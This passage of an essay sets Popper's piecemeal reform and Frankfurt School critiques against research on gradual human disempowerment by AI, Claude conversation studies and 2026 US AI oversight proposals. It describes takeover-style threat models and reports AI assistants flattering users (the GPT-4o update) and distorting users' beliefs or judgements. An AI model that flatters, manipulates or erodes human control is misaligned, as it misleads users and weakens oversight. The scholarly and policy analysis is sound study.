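Another omission is the choice of what to measure. Frisby summarises a related objection to Popper's social technology from Karl-Otto Apel, a philosopher who worked closely with Habermas. Apel argued that better feedback about results cannot settle which standards people should use, because they can settle that only by arguing with one another. The city might know *r* exactly and still not know whether 45 minutes is a fair journey to work, or whether Sandy's children ought to have a place to play. Adorno would have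 added that tenants may ask for little because they have never had more.

Finally, the formula takes *s* as given, although the people who press for reform are often those who suffer from the ill, and workers who spend three hours a day on buses have little time for public meetings. Suppose that, in the city where conditions worsen by 3 points a year and *r* is 0.05, the yearly improvement starts at 2 points but shrinks by a tenth of a point for every point the city has lost. If the improvement stayed constant, the share of workers who can find a suitable flat would fall ever more slowly towards 20 per cent. If it shrinks, the share reaches 20 per cent after about 14 years and keeps falling.

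## Gradual disempowerment by AI as a structural argument

An ill is especially hard to correct when it weakens the people who would have to correct it. Long bus journeys, for example, can leave workers no time for the public meetings where they could ask for better buses. Some AI researchers fear an ill of this kind across whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them as workers, officials, writers and even companions. Most earlier writers on the dangers of advanced AI described sudden disasters, such as a system seizing power from its makers.

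### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and his co-authors start from the claim that economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning they broadly produce what people want. They do not claim that the results are just. In their view, people keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting firms or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people educated, healthy and fairly content.

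An invented budget shows how this dependence works. A government collects 80 billion a year in taxes on wages and 20 billion in taxes on profits. Good schools cost 3 billion a year and make wages about 5 per cent higher. Without them the government would lose about 4 billion in tax, so it gains by keeping them, whatever the voters think. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, so that wages bring in 20 billion and profits 80 billion. By closing the schools, the government would save 3 billion and lose only 1 billion in tax. Parents could still vote for schools, but officials would no longer have a financial reason to want them.

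In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Someone with a calculator still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to decide what needs doing as well as do it, which would leave people with little other work to move to.

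Competition would drive the change. A manager who would rather keep her staff may have to replace them because rivals have done so and can charge less. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions make people more expensive to employ, while few such rules apply to AI. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes employers more reliant on AI. As AI systems earn and spend a growing share of money, firms have less reason to make what people want. People might still live comfortably on state payments or investments, which "Gradual Disempowerment" calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

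The argument about culture is that ideas and customs have so far spread only through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume much of what a culture produces, a harmful creed could spread without healthy human followers. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares humanity's position in that case with that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing traditional art but little influence over the states they live in.

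Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that angers them risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil tend to be less attentive to their citizens because they hardly tax them. With AI, a government could draw its revenue from automated firms and police its population with few recruits. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and explain them.

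Kulveit and colleagues expect that when people lose influence in one area, they will find it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, if AI replaced workers, a government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have money to spend on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. The argument requires no sudden leap in ability and no hostile AI, since every system might do exactly what its owner asks.

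The claim that people lose power once their work is no longer needed is open to doubt. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, because pensioners vote and have families. Norway remained a democracy after finding large oil reserves in 1969. Defenders of the argument could answer that pensioners are a minority supported by working relatives, and that Norway still needs its people to run almost everything except the oil wells. No country has yet had a majority of adults who are economically unnecessary, so neither example settles the matter.

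### How close this comes to the Frankfurt School

Kulveit and colleagues describe a structural ill in which managers, ministers and customers each act sensibly but together produce a result that hardly any of them would choose. Horkheimer made much the same point about firms and workers in 1937. The idea that a government payment moves a problem from the economy to the state also resembles Habermas's account of how a slump becomes a budget deficit.

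But the Frankfurt School and Kulveit's group judge the present in opposite ways. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that society already dominated its members, in large part because people depended on selling their labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have been protected because employers and governments depend on that labour. Both views can be true, since workers who must sell their labour can also withhold it.

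If Kulveit and colleagues are right, some of the Frankfurt School's reasoning is also undermined. Offe argued that capitalism cannot exist without the welfare state, because industry needs schooled and healthy workers. Adorno wrote that the system could not survive if it let the masses starve. Both assumed that the economy would keep needing people. A society whose economy no longer needed people could drop the welfare state without harming its industry, and the contradiction Offe described would end badly for those who relied on welfare.

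Kulveit and colleagues also use a different method. They describe ordinary causes, without claiming that a single process must produce both wealth and distress or that researchers need a special logic to understand it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to a short chain in which AI systems with general abilities displace human labour and people then lose their autonomy. Popper's situational logic would suit each link, because a researcher can describe a manager's position, for example, and show why replacing her staff makes sense.

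Kulveit and colleagues also suggest things to measure:

| Area | Possible measures of human influence |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output, AI's share of output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, unsupervised spending by AI |
| Culture | The share of widely read or watched material that people make, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI |
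| State | The complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts, policy and security, how far votes and consultations change outcomes |

This is far more than Adorno offered, but it isn't yet a forecast that could be proved wrong. Kulveit and colleagues don't say where the tipping points lie, or how high or low any measure would have to be for them to give up the argument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a clear formal framework for defining gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone, and that the decline might go unnoticed until people had already given up authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so depending on AI or temporarily handing over a decision does not qualify.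 Evidence from the next few years can therefore show at most whether people's influence is falling and whether they can still recover it.

It is also unclear how much influence people have to lose. Even in a democracy, most voters cannot order a company to switch off a data centre. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepted a version of this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He said that people's control over their governments is already weak, and that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them. If so, researchers should track how much governments and firms need people, as well as how often people get their way.

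### Kasirzadeh's accumulating risks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already proposed a gradual route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms slowly weaken institutions until a further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

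Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, when AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people who have lost trust in the news cannot agree on what to do about unemployment. Her account ends in a breakdown, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence while the economy grows and public services improve. This would be harder to notice because there may be no crisis to alert anyone.

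### Jedlička on missing resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both accounts from the standpoint of sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that they include only feedback that worsens the risk and leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. He thinks they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", and he recommends theories that put conflict at the centre. He cites a work by Ralf Dahrendorf, who reported on the Tübingen discussion.

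Past resistance to new technology gives Jedlička's argument some support. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios may use it. Jedlička also draws on reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to restore it. He expects AI to divide people into those whose livelihoods depend on it and those it has pushed aside, and the two groups may come into open conflict. The outcome may differ between the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ.

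Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. When customers believe that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, the bank fails. People who expect AI to take control may also act on that belief, early enough to stop it. He calls a reaction strong enough to redirect the development of AI a "social singularity", and it could come before the technical breakthrough that people fear. Popper argued that prophecies about history discourage people from attempting reform, but Jedlička hopes that an alarming forecast may provoke them into it.

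Jedlička's charge is slightly too strong, because resistance does appear in both accounts. Kasirzadeh allows for "local recoveries" along the way, and she mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and break them up before they had any effect. They also list possible countermeasures, though they think that limits on AI's influence would mostly buy time. The stronger form of Jedlička's objection is that resistance always loses or makes things worse in both accounts, and neither explains why it could not win.

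Duvenaud has also replied that people may all see a danger coming and still fail to cooperate against it, as happened before the First World War. He adds that governments may refuse to let citizens use AI that could organise an effective protest, and keep the most capable systems for themselves. But he admitted that AI could help people understand what is happening and act together, and said it is not at all clear which effect will be stronger.

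*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a different reason to expect resistance to fade. If officials come to see human deliberation as slow and inefficient, they delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making and challenging decisions and become worse at both, which makes further delegation look sensible. A council that has let an AI system allocate its housing for ten years may have nobody left who could show that the system was wrong.

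Defenders could also argue that the success of past resistance depended on bargaining power. The film writers won because the studios needed scripts that only they could supply. The Luddites had less to bargain with, and the government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of their revolt was often short-lived. If a strike works only while employers need the strikers, resistance to AI would be most effective early and weaken as AI improved. However, people who have lost their jobs can still exert pressure as voters and consumers.

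The disagreement depends on whether people get better or worse at pushing back as they lose influence. Suppose that their influence starts at 100 on a hypothetical scale, and that AI reduces it by 3 points a year while people at first win back 1. If Jedlička is right, losses make people angrier and better organised. If they win back an extra tenth of a point each year for every point they have lost so far, their influence settles at 80. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, losses leave people with less to bargain with. If they win back a tenth of a point less each year for every point lost, they stop recovering anything after about five years and have no influence left after about 35. After two years, influence is about 96 in both cases, so a researcher who measured only its level could not tell which was happening. It would be more useful to examine whether people's attempts to regain control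 are succeeding more or less often.

Jedlička does not estimate this either. He concedes that a suppressed revolt may strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest broke out.

### What happens in conversations with AI

The most detailed evidence concerns individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

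The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not their own, or act against their own values. They did not count every kind of dependence. Someone who forgets how to steer by the stars because she has satellite navigation has lost a skill but, on their definition, no power over her life. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations on a scale from none to severe and grouped them into summaries. Over 95 per cent of the ratings came within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly loose test on a scale with only four levels.

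Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might severely distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. When the researchers included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

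In some conversations users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and then seemed to send the AI's words unchanged. Others asked the AI to decide whether they or their relatives were in the right. Signs of resulting harm were rarer still. About 0.048 per cent of conversations showed users adopting a false belief, and 0.018 per cent showed them acting in a way that seemed at odds with their values. Some users in the second group regretted the messages they had sent, and one summary includes the remark "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice do not return to the same conversation to say so.

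The trend is more worrying but harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm stayed below 10 per cent but rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and then fell at the end of the period.

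Users rated these risky conversations more favourably than average. Those who had adopted a false belief also gave more favourable ratings, but those whose actions or judgements showed signs of harm gave much less favourable ones. This fits Adorno's warning that people's satisfaction does not prove that nothing is wrong. However, the researchers found this pattern through an ordinary empirical test, comparing what users said with what happened in the conversation. They also accept that some people may want to defer to someone else, as adults freely do with doctors.

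The study cannot show that people are losing influence over institutions. Someone who lets an AI write their love letters may still vote, strike and choose an employer as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link but did not test it. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams tend to accept the AI's judgements, more of society's work will express values that nobody holds. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people at work over several years, whereas this study examined each conversation separately.

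### Work, opinion and public offices

If AI were already replacing people across the economy, labour's share of output should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues cite data in which the American share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Other measures show a drop of several points after 2000, long before firms had chatbots, so a falling share would not by itself show that AI was responsible. A steady share would not refute the argument, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow for a time and then collapse before machines can do every task.

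Public reactions count against the idea that people would not notice. Jedlička cites surveys in which the public is divided over AI's effects on jobs, trust and government, and he thinks many people already feel threatened by it. He also lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and union bargaining over AI. He notes that when companies dismiss staff, whom the public blames may matter more than whether AI was the real cause. But he grants that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. The negative feedback he describes requires people to organise and succeed as well as worry, and so far there is more evidence of worry than of success.

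The evidence on public offices is thinner. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that members of the House of Commons use AI to help write their speeches. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want such tools because AI can process information around the clock and may cost less than human staff. But an official's use of AI does not show who decided what the official wrote. An official who drafts letters with AI and spends the time saved on meeting claimants may make better decisions and be easier to hold to account, while one who signs whatever the AI drafts has given up part of the job. To tell these cases apart, a department could record how often its staff change or reject AI drafts, and whether citizens who appeal against a decision reach a person who can overturn it.

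## Whether small reforms could stop gradual disempowerment

A department that recorded how often its staff rejected AI drafts could act on the figures, for example by giving staff more time to check each letter. Popper would have recognised this as a piecemeal reform. It is harder to say whether many such reforms could stop gradual disempowerment. Nobody seems to have used the arguments of Popper, Albert, Adorno or Habermas to answer that question, so the comparison below is an inference from their texts.

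Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026), in *The Open Future and its Enemies*, echo Popper's title but borrow from Habermas the idea that money and power colonise the lifeworld. They argue that a few technology companies now extend this colonisation into people's minds by collecting personal data, predicting behaviour and steering it. They fear an "AI dictatorship", which an alliance of very rich companies and powerful states could establish without superintelligence. Identifiable people would be responsible for that, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors describe a loss of human influence that hardly anyone intends. Voters may be able to remove a government that abuses AI, and a court can break up a company, but neither step changes a manager's reasons for replacing her staff with AI.

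*The Open Society and its AI* (2024) starts from Popper and presents lawyers, accountants and civil administrators as the "piecemeal social engineers" who solve an open society's problems. It also mentions the Horizon scandal, in which neither the Post Office nor its supplier Fujitsu could control the accounting system they had deployed. Horizon reported losses that had never happened, and British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices between 1999 and 2015. A High Court judge found in 2019 that faults in the system could have caused such losses, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. Although lawyers, accountants and officials took part throughout, the correction took about 20 years.

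### How far Popper's conditions hold

Popper's method depends on a visible harm, a traceable cause, a reversible step, free critics and the power to correct.

Sudden harms from AI are becoming easier to see. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems. An AI agent that deleted a hospital's records would be an obvious case to report. But suppose a council overrules its housing software 40 times in one year, 20 times in the next and never in the third. No incident has occurred, although the staff may have stopped judging the cases for themselves. The software may also have improved, so even someone who saw the figures might not recognise a harm.

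Reformers also can't rely on complaints, because misled users gave favourable ratings in the study of Claude conversations. Regular measurement would help. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan to measure specific benefits and harms and to study labour market disruption, but they announced their research organisation, STABL, only in November.

Companies can sometimes trace the cause of a fault in one product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised foolish plans. The company restored the earlier version within days. It then reported that it had made several changes at once, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they might have caused the flattery. Popper described this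 difficulty in tracing causes when he warned against introducing several health reforms in the same year. OpenAI could at least compare the old and new models' answers to the same questions.

If courts, schools and employers all adopt AI within two years and fewer people then vote, researchers will struggle to tell which change was responsible, or whether any was. They could compare regions that adopted AI at different times, but the comparison becomes less useful if competition pushes every region to adopt it at once.

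Some steps are clearly reversible. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The staff's union argued at the national workplace tribunal that call numbers were rising. In August the bank admitted a mistake and let the 45 people keep their jobs. The case met all five of Popper's conditions, but the bank gave way because the system could not yet handle the calls. If a later version can handle them, the union will have a weaker case, and by then the bank may have few people who know the work.

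Customers can also resist a reversal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many people protested, some because they had grown attached to the old one. The company brought it back for paying users within days.

Free criticism is the condition that holds best, at least in democracies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. These employees depend on the companies for their salaries, yet they evidently feel able to criticise the race they are in. This is evidence against any claim that companies have already manipulated the public into contentment. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay that synthesises existing work without new data, raises a more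 serious doubt. It argues that plans for governing AI assume a society that still thinks and functions well enough to carry them out. If people lose that ability, critics may still be free to speak, but few listeners may be able to judge what they say.

The power to correct is the weakest of the five. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to publish information, report incidents and accept outside audits. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but could agree on little. Critics had therefore reached the people in power without getting a correction.

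Institutions may also run out of capacity. Von Mallinckrodt's *When Societal Transformation Outpaces Institutional Correction* uses mathematical models to argue that problems an institution could manage separately may overwhelm it together, though he has not tested this on historical cases. For example, an inspectorate that can settle ten complaints about AI a month could cope if any three of courts, schools, hospitals and benefit offices each sent it three a month. If all four did, its backlog would grow by two a month and reach 24 after a year. Hiring another inspector would solve the problem. An AI system that settled the complaints might too, but it would add to the dependence on AI that the inspectorate exists to check.

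Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, go further and argue that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently. The stalled bills are some evidence for this. The Australian bank and the withdrawn ChatGPT update are evidence against such a general claim, although in both cases a single company could correct the problem by itself.

### The remedies on offer

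The remedy closest to taking effect is an accord between the White House and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

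Three bills in Congress would make oversight compulsory. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations check developers but would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

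The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much companies put into developing new models, and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. That last power matters to anyone worried about the speed of change, because Popper's method needs time for people to judge the results of each step. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

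All three bills are mainly about dangerous models, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require one. A company could pass every audit and sell a safe system that employers across the country use to replace their staff. The SAFE AI Act would let regulators require "meaningful human oversight", but only from companies that develop AI. A benefits office that approved whatever its software recommended wouldn't break any of these rules.

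Kulveit and colleagues address the loss of influence more directly. They would measure it, require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenue to support people's participation in important sectors. But the more profit such a limit costs firms, the more reason they have to get round it. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. A tenant could use a delegate against a landlord's AI, but would need to understand the dispute to tell whether the delegate was arguing well. Finally, they call for research on keeping the economy, culture and the state aligned with people all at once, which nobody yet knows how to do.

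Kapoor and colleagues recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. They criticise both people who rely mainly on slowing AI and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery, slow clinical trials may keep patients from benefiting, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster. This fits Popper's approach well, since a regulator can change one rule for some trials and compare the results.

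Kapoor and colleagues' approach and the disempowerment argument conflict over jobs that institutions still need people to do. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. On Kulveit's account, a legal system that needs human lawyers has a reason to listen to them. Cheap AI advice would help people who cannot afford a lawyer, so a legislature might allow it while requiring a human judge to decide each case.

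Other proposals would slow or stop AI development. Lifland and colleagues suggest delaying systems above a set level of capability, perhaps first in the United States and later elsewhere. They expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Senator John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI "kill switch". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Congress had no timetable for voting on either.

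The table sorts the remedies from small steps to changes in society as a whole.

| Remedy | Scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors and safety teams at six companies | Small step | Voluntary, due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Small step | Bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Small step | Bill, not law |
| Human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue | Small steps in many places | Proposals |
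| Institutional reform and resilience | Small steps that could add up to a large change | New research programme |
| SAFE AI Act | Small step in form, but could slow a whole industry | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Slowing AI above a set capability | Change to a whole industry, later worldwide | Tentative proposals |
| Ban on superintelligence | Change to a whole industry | Bill, not law |
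| Aligning economy, culture and state together | Change to the whole society | Research aim without a design |

### Whether a pause is a utopian experiment

A follower of Popper would distrust a pause in AI development, and would distrust a plan to redesign the economy even more. No country has tried either with AI, and the result would be hard to judge. If a worldwide pause lasted five years and no disaster followed, its supporters would say it had worked and its opponents would say there had been no danger.

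Enforcing a worldwide pause would also require an authority with the right to inspect large computing centres everywhere and punish those who refused. Its officials would control access to the most powerful technology available, and they would have reasons to hide any harm the pause had caused, such as delaying a medicine. Popper opposed sweeping plans largely because of these two dangers. Redesigning the economy so that firms no longer gained by replacing people would require officials to supervise nearly every employer.

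This is a strong argument against redesigning the economy. It is weaker against a pause with an end date and a public review, which would leave courts, parliaments and most firms as they are. A legislature could lift the pause, though companies might have lost staff and customers in the meantime. Popper's standard had more to do with caution than with scale, so such a pause might count as piecemeal.

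The rapid adoption of AI across an economy is a large experiment, and there may soon be no similar country without AI to compare it with. Popper's defender could answer that thousands of firms test AI separately and can drop it when it fails, as the Australian bank did. Many separate trials are safer than one central plan. But each firm checks its own costs and sales, and none measures whether voters are losing influence over the state.

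The power needed to enforce a pause depends on how many people can build advanced AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said that it dealt with only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An elected government can supervise so few companies without becoming a dictatorship. But Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If many people can run and improve these models, inspectors would have to watch far more than a few companies, and Popper's warning would apply much more strongly.

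A pause would also leave existing models in use, so managers could keep replacing staff with them. It might give reformers more time, but they would still need reforms to carry out.

### Who chooses the small steps

Horkheimer and Adorno would probably have asked who designed the reforms. The auditors' deadlines came out of a meeting between the companies and the task force, and each company will hire its own auditor. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

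Companies have drafted laws too. In October 2026 the press obtained an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model even harder. The next month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). AI companies know their products better than most legislators do, so it is reasonable to consult them. The Frankfurt objection is that if the institutions choosing the reforms are losing touch with what people want, they will choose the reforms that disturb the institutions least.

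The record in Congress during 2026 doesn't show proposals getting weaker as companies gain influence, which the objection implies should happen. Criticism changed the proposals within months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and a Republican colleague that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. Safety advocates also attacked Anthropic's draft soon after it leaked, and the company promised to rewrite its wording on state laws.

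But these are only proposals, and the commitments nearest to taking effect are the ones the companies accepted voluntarily, as Horkheimer or Adorno would have expected. A better test of their objection to small reforms would be whether Congress passes a binding rule that the companies oppose, and whether it still restrains them years later. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act with its limits on growth intact, and regulators were still enforcing them after five years, the objection would have failed in this case. If each new version of the bill had weaker limits, the objection would look much stronger.

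The objection also applies to large changes. The same Congress would have to enact a pause, and the same companies would lobby over its length and exceptions. Anyone who thinks these institutions are too compromised to choose an auditor has to explain why they would design a good pause, or name another institution that could, and Horkheimer did not name one.

Habermas's complaint that officials bargain with organised interests before any public discussion is more useful to a reformer. An ordinary reform could deal with part of the problem. A government could charge AI companies a levy, let a public body choose the auditors and pay them from the levy, and require the auditors to publish their findings. Popper would have had no reason to object, since the change would make criticism freer and a government could reverse it.

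Employers could give staff a similar role by letting them examine and challenge plans to hand their work to AI. Unions could probably win this right more easily now, while employers still need their members.
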